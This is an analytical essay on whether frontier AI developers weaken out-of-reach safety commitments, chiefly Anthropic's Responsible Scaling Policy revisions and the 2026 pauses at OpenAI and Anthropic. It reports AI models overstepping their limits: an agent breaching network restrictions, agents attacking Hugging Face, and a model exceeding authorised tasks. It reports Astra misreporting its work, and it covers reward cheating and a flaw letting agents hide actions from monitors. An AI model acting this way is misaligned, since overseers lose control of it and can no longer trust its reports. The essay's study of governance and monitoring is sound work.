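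SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing, so the fine alone probably won't deter a developer from making an ambitious promise. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy might worry the developer more. Lawyers reviewing a draft framework will notice that the law sets no minimum level of protection against theft, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. They can also move ambitious language into a separate document, as Anthropic could with its two frameworks. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to that document, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company misled people about its plans than that it lacked a safeguard.

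## Do out-of-reach promises get weakened later?

A developer can usually change its own framework, so it can avoid breaking a promise it can't keep by withdrawing the promise before a model reaches the threshold. Critics who want graders to mark such promises down expect developers to do this. The fullest test of that prediction is Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its requirement to guard against states stealing models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its current version of the threshold for such models.

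### The policy before 2026

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But during those years, Anthropic made it much easier for itself to lower the safeguards.

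The first version had a very narrow escape clause, which an ordinary competitor with weak security would not have triggered. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe soon unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defence.

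Version 2.0, published in October 2024, introduced the broader escape clause that version 2.2 kept. The clause could apply if a competitor with weaker safeguards approached a threshold and posed a serious risk to the world, even if the competitor was not malicious and catastrophe was not close. Anthropic could reasonably expect this to happen because several companies were working towards the same abilities. The promise to pause sounded as firm as before, but ordinary competition could now release Anthropic from it.

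The same version replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 measures with general standards that the measures had to meet. Anthropic wanted the freedom to adapt as it learned more. SaferAI called the update a step backwards because it made the policy less specific.

Anthropic then added to its hardest promises. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the work of a junior researcher, and the more demanding AI R&D-5, which required security against states. It also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. The separate AI R&D-5 threshold lasted eleven months.

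### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company revised it four times in the next five months. The table compares version 2.2 with the last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
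| Models that help expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3 safeguards for more kinds of use; security of roughly SL4 recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that can replace a junior AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has controlled the risk of misaligned models | No separate threshold |
| Models that dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Research projects, monitoring and outside review; security of roughly SL4 recommended to the whole industry |
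| Pausing | Required if adequate safeguards are missing, subject to the escape clause | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. GovAI describes the policy change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts with modest requirements and will raise them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

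The version 3.4 policy requires Anthropic to pause, or at least delay, in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until it matches their safety. Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, though Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

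Several firm promises remain, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting of breaches and the yearly outside review. Anthropic still cannot use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. New promises include publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits important information. GovAI says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even its remaining promises about safeguards.

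Anthropic also removed some commitments unrelated to state-proof security. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which the old policy had only kept under assessment. The policy gave no reason, but GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework.

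### The three reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic blamed a combination of unclear evidence about its models, an unfavourable political climate, and requirements that were very hard to meet alone.

Anthropic had hoped to use a model crossing a threshold as a warning to governments and other companies, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade them. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available before the trials finish.

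Uncertainty alone would not have made the old policy unworkable. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards because version 2.2 required it to treat doubtful cases as crossings. But the same rule becomes much harder to follow when the next safeguard is out of reach. Anthropic would have had to pause because it could not rule out a danger, with little evidence to convince its competitors to pause too.

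Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and economic growth first. Karnofsky gives politics less weight. He was disappointed by the lack of regulation but called it old news, and said the main purpose of the revision was to correct design flaws. The political climate explains why governments had not helped, but not why Anthropic changed its policy when it did.

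The claim about impossible requirements is the weakest of the three as Anthropic presented it. The company quoted RAND's judgement that nobody can currently achieve SL5, but GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. In Version 2.2, Anthropic did expect that AI R&D-5 might need something stronger than ASL-4. But Version 3.4 still says that "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be enough for a model that can automate research, depending on which attackers remain a threat.

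Anthropic's difficulty was therefore mostly a lack of time. Its leaders thought its models might cross the relevant thresholds within two years, which Karnofsky considered too soon to achieve state-proof security. The company could have waited, but it believed waiting would do harm. Version 3.4 argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the more responsible ones would be less able to improve safety. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

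The safeguard was so difficult that keeping the promise would have required a long pause. Competition made Anthropic unwilling to accept that pause, though a company with no rivals could have kept the same promise.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe enough

The pressure Karnofsky describes on the people judging Anthropic's models began before the company changed its policy, and it depended on ambiguous evidence. A clear test result would leave staff little room for bias, but when the result is unclear, someone must decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

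Anthropic had more to lose by deciding too early that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 than by deciding too late. An early decision might have forced it to stop for years while its competitors continued, whereas a late one would have let it carry on as usual, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. Karnofsky also thought that declaring a crossing would do the public little good, so even employees who cared more about safety than profit had a reason to resist it. Anthropic faced the same pressure when judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

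This incentive can distort the result even if nobody lies, because people tend to ask for more evidence before they accept a conclusion they dislike. GovAI adds that the incentive could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

The last such judgement under the old policy shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether this happened. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, a judgement it admitted was partly subjective. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but the consequences of crossing would have been fairly mild, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and would only have had to add a written case that it had controlled the risks from misaligned models. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covers some of the same material. The strongest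 pressure would have come at AI R&D-5, and Anthropic removed that threshold's requirement before it had to decide whether a model had crossed it.

A company can also relieve the pressure by redefining the threshold. Version 3.0 had a single threshold for automated research, which kept the AI R&D-5 test of two years of progress in one year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test meant doubling the speed at which AI systems improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the speed of improvement is harder, because researchers who do twice as much work do not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.

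In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. The rate of progress must now be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Suppose AI systems normally improve each year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase. Now suppose something like a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than it was before the slowdown.

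Anthropic gives a sensible reason for this. It wants to detect when AI progress begins to speed itself up, and steady progress is weaker evidence of that. Anthropic would also still cross the threshold if models replaced all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. But both clarifications ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner.

### The threshold arrives

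On 5 November 2026 METR published two studies of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The other study, by METR, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

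Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic agreed, at least about the threshold. The prospectus it had filed for investors before selling shares to the public had warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The day before, its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

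Version 2.2 would probably have applied too, because it also counted projected progress. Its definition was not identical, since it compared growth in effective compute for the world's most capable model with the 2018 to 2024 average. If Anthropic had kept AI R&D-5 and reached the same conclusion, it would have had to provide security against state theft, pause, or use its escape clause. The current policy instead requires it to pursue its research projects and monitoring, and to have outsiders review its reports if it cuts out important information.

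As the critics predicted, the promise stood while the threshold was distant, and Anthropic withdrew it before it could stop the company from training models. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and months in advance, and could not then have been sure when the threshold would arrive.

The November decision also partly supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can report risks more honestly if doing so will not force it to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed even though it had narrowed the definition four months earlier. But it may have been responding to METR's newly published findings, or to the legal risk of misleading investors in a prospectus. If METR is right that the July models may already have crossed the threshold, Anthropic was also slow to say so even though little depended on the answer.

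Outsiders cannot easily tell whether out-of-reach promises get weakened later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

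### Pause, use the escape clause, or revise openly

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund considered three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the pause commitment and pause when its safeguards were not ready. By Anthropic's own reasoning, it would then have fallen behind and become less able to do safety research. The second was to keep the commitment but invoke the escape clause when its safeguards were not ready. This would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. The third was to drop the commitment, explain why, and promise more transparency in return.

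Williams and Freund prefer the last option, although they first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, so they think dropping the commitment lost less than critics feared.

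They still count the loss as real, because breaking a pause commitment would have hurt Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk but releases the model anyway.

Williams and Freund's argument also assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have paused will not accept that as an excuse, because whether to pause was Anthropic's decision. Williams and Freund do argue that if Anthropic cannot act safely alone because competitors won't follow, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation that would bind all the companies, and they think its efforts have lagged.

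Another option was to keep the old requirement until a model reached the threshold, in case state-proof security turned out to be easier than expected. Karnofsky rejected this because the requirement was already distorting the company's planning and risk assessments. Teams would also have had to work from two incompatible plans, one with achievable goals and one with goals that would make the risk very low. He feared that a last-minute change would teach other developers to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and thought the last minute might come "relatively soon". He was right about the timing, as waiting would have given Anthropic less than nine more months. That was not enough time to build SL4, and the change would have looked much worse.

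Williams and Freund also worry about other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, calls its own promises unrealistic, others may weaken theirs without publishing the risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic added to compensate.

### What other developers had already changed

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic and other companies for retreating from promises to pause. The others may not have been copying version 3.0, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on competitors a year earlier.

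In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to present some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that some safeguards, such as protecting model weights, benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. A year later Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around a similar distinction between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry.

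In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 escape clause but has more conditions.

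Both companies acted because of competition, and neither change lowered a particular safeguard on the day it took effect. The changes could therefore weaken promises that are easy to keep as well as those that are out of reach. A filter against biological misuse is feasible, but a company that uses one may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that developers don't always weaken a requirement when it becomes burdensome. When it suspected that Astra might reach its highest cybersecurity threshold, it held back its largest training run while it strengthened its safeguards, and did not use the competitor clause. It announced a rewrite of its framework that summer after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, not because it had found a requirement impossible. The case is less comparable to AI R&D-5 than it first appears, because OpenAI could improve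 its monitoring and containment in weeks, whereas Anthropic expected that state-proof security might take years.

### Do companies keep the promises they can meet?

According to its change logs, Anthropic weakened several promises that it could have kept. The table also lists the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Change | Could the developer have kept the promise? | Main reason for the change |
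|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of every three | Yes | Quality of the tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024: no fixed safety margin below each threshold | No, nobody could measure it reliably | Missing science |
| Anthropic, October 2024: early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own no longer trigger ASL-3 | Yes, once ASL-3 was ready | Lower estimate of the danger |
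| Google DeepMind, February 2025: some safeguards may depend on what others do | Some of them | Competition |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Probably | Simplicity |
| OpenAI, April 2025: requirements may fall if a competitor does less | Most of them | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Probably not in time | Lower estimate of the danger, and perhaps difficulty |
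| Anthropic, February 2026: no binding requirement for security against states | Only by pausing | Competition, because the safeguard would take too long |

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing an easy target. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late. It said that the delay had improved the tests and that a three-month cycle encouraged rushed work, so it doubled the interval. Anthropic had also made a promise it could not have kept, which was to maintain a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute so that its tests would give enough warning before a model reached a threshold. It admitted that it could not predict such a margin with confidence, and replaced the number with informal forecasts.

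The change to ASL-3 security is harder to classify. Anthropic stopped requiring the standard to cover weight theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the main danger from a model that helps amateurs make weapons is that many people might use it without filters, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. For automated research, it was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within.

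This is a reasonable argument about risk, but Anthropic published it the same month it had to meet the standard, and Karnofsky doubts the company could have stopped such insiders by then. A company that finds a requirement too hard has a strong motive to conclude that it was also unnecessary, and an outsider reading the change log sees only the claim that it was unnecessary.

Anthropic weakened about as many promises it could keep as promises it could not. But it had made far more promises it could keep, and most of them survived, including its filters against weapons misuse and its procedures for reporting breaches. None of its hardest requirements survived as an unconditional promise. The changes also had different effects. Testing every six months instead of every three leaves the protection largely intact, while moving security against state attackers into a list of recommendations removes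 the obligation to provide it.

Targets chosen because they are achievable also get delayed or dropped, though usually for more ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. But it postponed an inventory of what extreme security would require from May to September so staff could work on more general security improvements. In October it retired a goal on checking that Claude follows its written principles, partly because one of the planned checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. In these cases Anthropic changed its priorities, and nothing suggests the work was impossible.

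The sample is too small to estimate how often companies weaken out-of-reach promises. Most of the cases come from one company, which publishes unusually detailed change logs and so may look worse than developers that revise their frameworks quietly. The cases are also not independent, because the companies compete, read one another's frameworks and face the same governments. Other demanding promises may have survived only because no model has yet triggered them.

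The timing of the changes is more informative than their number. Anthropic narrowed its requirement on insider threats in the same month it applied ASL-3, and withdrew its requirement for security against state attackers once its leaders thought the thresholds might be only two years away. Both requirements were just as difficult when the company first wrote them, so difficulty alone did not prompt either change.

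## How can a grader tell inability from unwillingness?

In his essay on the policy change, Karnofsky thought Anthropic could keep its promise of security against state attackers in time only by pausing for a long time or by focusing on security so heavily that it would amount to a pause. So Anthropic could have kept the promise, but Karnofsky thought it would have had to give up too much.

In the same essay he wrote that protecting weights from the best-equipped states seemed "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". On this account, Anthropic could have had either security or speed, and he argued for speed. He judges safety measures by how much risk they remove per unit of "business pain", which is a reasonable way to set priorities but applies only to measures a company is able to take.

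The deadline was also partly Anthropic's choice. The requirement applied once one of the company's models crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could have given its engineers more time by training that model later.

Karnofsky objected to waiting because he thought rivals would go ahead. He allowed that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, though he didn't find that plausible. His objection is about competition, and a grader who can choose only between "unable" and "unwilling" will misdescribe it.

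### Cannot, will not, and will only if others do

A developer is unable to provide a safeguard if it could not produce one with any spending or delay it could plan for. For example, nobody knows how to reliably screen training data for planted material. A developer is unwilling if it could accept the spending and delay but would refuse even if every rival accepted them too. The remaining case is a developer that will provide the safeguard only if others do. Long pauses fall into this category under Anthropic's current policy, because it requires a delay only when the company has a clear lead or its competitors have already made themselves safe.

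A company's claim that it would slow down if its rivals did is hard to check because that condition has never been met. Economists would usually call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. An enforceable agreement solves a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky says today's situation is different because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

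That observation alone doesn't prove his point, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a rival that stops. He also has to show that some companies would rather race than slow down together. If he is right about that, no voluntary agreement could include those companies, and one that says "we would if everyone did" commits itself to nothing unless governments step in. A developer that says this but does nothing to win over governments or rivals behaves the same way as one that would refuse in any case.

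### Questions a grader can ask

A claim that nobody can do something is the easiest to check, because one counterexample refutes it. Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone else has done what a framework requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A competitor could still argue that such monitoring is too expensive, but not that it is impossible.

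The lack of an example proves much less. Perhaps nobody has built a safeguard because nobody has tried, and companies that all held back would then excuse one another. SaferAI's peer ceiling doesn't help here because it measures what companies have written. Anthropic's policy contains a version of this test. According to GovAI, the company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the costs are comparable. Anthropic judges both conditions, so it could avoid the duty by finding the evidence weak or the cost high.

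A developer that calls a safeguard too hard should be able to state how much money, how many people and how long a delay it would need. Good evidence would be a budget and schedule that an outsider has checked against the company's accounts. Some figures are already public in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a company-wide push that began in April. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set criteria, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic therefore put security ahead of its products for a few months, soon after it gave up its promise of security against states.

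A company can inflate its estimate of a safeguard's cost by pricing the most elaborate version, or by assuming that its release dates cannot move. The grader should therefore ask for two cost estimates, one that keeps the release schedule and one that allows delays. If the safeguard is out of reach only under the first estimate, the obstacle is the schedule.

Dated documents can show whether the developer disclosed the difficulty before it needed the excuse. Anthropic does poorly on this test, because in 2025 it called its required safeguards achievable, and it published its doubts that it could resist state attackers only when it withdrew the requirement. But a rule that rewarded every disclosure would be easy to exploit, since a lawyer could add "may not prove feasible" to each promise. To be informative, a warning has to name the safeguard, the obstacle and the likely delay.

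A developer's record on earlier targets is evidence of how well it judges its own abilities. Anthropic delivered its filters against weapons misuse, but narrowed its ASL-3 security standard the same month it had to meet that standard. A company with a perfect record may have chosen easy targets, so the grader needs each target's original wording and date, the result, and preferably confirmation from an outsider. In its account of its spring security work, Anthropic wrote that "most teams had met these" but did not list the criteria, so the claim is hard to weigh.

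If a company blames its rivals, the most useful test is whether it campaigns for the common rules it says it needs, as GovAI challenged Anthropic to do. After GovAI found its efforts lagging, Anthropic called on 31 August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", and reported that some of its leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter asking for more coordination. In a September analysis of its models' security incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe, and said it supports coordination partly because the science is unsettled.

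OpenAI reports in *Pacing our model development* that it called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A legislature could write these requirements into law, but they would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already pays for. A company seeking an advantage might therefore make the same request as one that sincerely wants common rules. A company can also praise coordination in general while opposing each bill, so lobbying records and positions on named bills are better evidence than blog posts.

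Independent experts can help with the technical question, though a developer that picks its own experts can usually find some who agree with it. Many of the people who know most about protecting weights work for AI companies or for governments that won't discuss the subject. RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could stop the most capable states. A grader would learn more by asking each expert when a safeguard could be ready and how much it would cost than by asking whether it is feasible, since experts who disagree about feasibility may only be assuming different budgets.

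Precedents, costs and expert opinion can help a grader separate what a developer cannot do from what it could do if it accepted the costs. The developer's efforts to get common rules adopted help show whether it would act if others were bound too, or would refuse regardless. Its disclosures and its record on past targets help the grader judge how far to trust its own answers to these questions, but don't settle either one.

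### Four promises

The table applies the questions to SL5 security, SL4 security, outside review of risk reports, and a pause. The developer is Anthropic unless the table names another company, because Anthropic has published the most about why it withdrew or limited such promises.

| Question | SL5 security | SL4 security | Outside review of risk reports | A pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has any peer done it? | No | Unknown, since companies don't publish their level | Yes, OpenAI in a pilot | Yes, for weeks and in part |
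| What would it take? | Equipment still in development, isolated sites, perhaps government help | Years of work, hardware limits, slower research | Staff time, and showing secrets to outsiders | No new technology, but lost ground to rivals |
| Did the developer disclose the difficulty beforehand? | Not clearly | No, it called its safeguards achievable | Yes, when it set the rule | Partly, through the escape clause |
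| Has it met related targets? | ASL-3 only, after narrowing it | ASL-3 only, after narrowing it | Yes, METR published reviews in November 2026 | It withdrew the promise before the threshold arrived |
| Does it press for the rules or help it needs? | It supports coordinated pacing, which would buy time | It recommends SL4 to the whole industry | GovAI thinks it could do more to create reviewers | Yes, in general terms since August 2026 |
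| Do independent experts call it out of reach? | Mostly, for now | RAND did not | GovAI does not | No, they dispute whether it is wise |
| Most likely category | Cannot yet | Will only if others do | Can, but promises it only in narrow cases | Can, but for long pauses will only if others do |

SL5 comes closest to real inability, since RAND called it impossible in 2024 and nobody has built it since. But a company that cannot reach SL5 in 2028 may have been able to start work on it in 2024, when RAND published its list of measures. The grader should check when the slowest parts of the work, such as new chip protections, had to begin and whether the developer began them. If the developer is unable to reach SL5 because it earlier refused to start, the grader should count that as unwillingness.

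The case for inability is much weaker for SL4. Anthropic will now go beyond its current protection only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead, which is almost by definition conditional willingness. Its spring security work blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights. These steps are useful but resemble RAND's measures for SL3 more than the hardware limits RAND lists for SL4. They show that Anthropic can redirect staff to security, but not whether it would keep doing so for the years SL4 might take.

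Outside review is a more mixed case. GovAI reports that Anthropic requires it only in narrow cases, citing a lack of well-established organisations to do the job. Karnofsky described real difficulties. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company publicly, and Anthropic could not easily answer without revealing secrets. He also wanted reviewers with no ties that might bias them, who are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. He expected government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on a particular company.

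Yet he also said that credible candidates existed, and that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally have been somewhat lower. It wasn't lower partly because his team had prioritised other work in its limited time. GovAI adds that Anthropic could help create reviewers by committing to work with them, since such organisations are more likely to form if they expect customers.

Events since October have weakened the claim that there are no suitable reviewers. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards,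 but they had not verified the fixes. METR published its reviews of Anthropic two weeks later. Two small non-profits may not be enough to review the whole industry, and Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence before publication. Still, review at this level is possible, and a developer that won't promise it should give a reason other than a lack of reviewers.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

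The evidence on pausing is better than for the other three, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work in 2026.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments in which it trains models | Roughly a month |
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
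| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks", and longer for some |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| Announced 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back in November |

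OpenAI had also suspended access to one model, trained for long tasks, before the August pauses. Limited internal use had revealed failures that tests before deployment missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

Anthropic's freeze in April was the mildest of these steps. The company had found that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview for a similar reason. In August, it paused training in the riskier environments while it built a classifier to catch models trying to escape,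 and it had resumed most of this training by the end of the month. It also suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

OpenAI made its August pauses because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in its framework. It therefore acted as an if-then commitment requires, slowing down while it put the safeguards in place, and it did not wait for its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks before. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

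September's pause was wider. An agent in a training run had found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, decided not to resume training that model, and then extended the pause to its other most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own defences again. Those attacks exposed more weaknesses, which it fixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that 11 days passed between the start of the pause and 1 October.

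These episodes show that leading developers can stop. Staff can halt large training runs at short notice, and a company can make that decision alone and survive, so a developer that breaks a promise to pause has chosen to do so.

Short pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer could pause for a year or more. During its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also went on. The company also knew roughly what it had to fix. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI, while pausing part of its work on Astra, said it would eventually release the model, which it did in September. A developer waiting for proof of alignment could not promise an eventual release.

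The ground a company loses to rivals also grows much faster than the length of the pause. If a company stood still while a rival kept to the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, the rival would gain about 15 per cent in two weeks, because 35 raised to the power of 14/365 is roughly 1.15. The rival would gain a factor of 35 in a year and more than 40,000 in three years. These figures exaggerate the loss, since a paused company can still do research and learn from what its rivals publish. But they show why a company might readily accept a two-week pause and refuse a year-long one.

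OpenAI complained that even the short September pause hurt its competitive position, and it decided for itself when to end each pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing over the summer to go public, after which they would have to justify a long delay to new shareholders.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra went further in one respect, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model exceeded the limits of its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said more would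 follow soon (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Customers also dislike assistants that misreport their work, so the company had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

The events of 2026 don't test Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would pause alone for long, because no company has yet been bound by a promise to pause until it had a safeguard that was years away. Anthropic would have come closest in November if it had kept its old requirement.

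He did say that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document that he may turn into a public one. He doubts that anyone could state those circumstances precisely enough to make them a commitment. Even a rough public list would help a grader, who could then compare events with the conditions under which the company had said it would pause alone. Without such a list, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that is waiting for the right conditions from one that would never pause.

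## How much credit should a credible plan earn?

A developer that cannot yet build a promised safeguard may be paying engineers to work on it, or may have done nothing since it wrote the promise. If graders mark both cases alike, they give companies no reason to start. If they give marks to any document called a plan, companies can earn those marks without doing the work. Graders therefore need a way to recognise a credible plan and a rule for how many marks it adds.

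### What a credible plan contains

A promise to reach SL5 security by 2029 gives a grader nothing to check until then. Dated milestones, such as an isolated test site by next June and hardware limits on outgoing data a year later, would show much sooner whether the work was on schedule. The milestones should describe results, since a company can truthfully say it has begun a project after doing very little.

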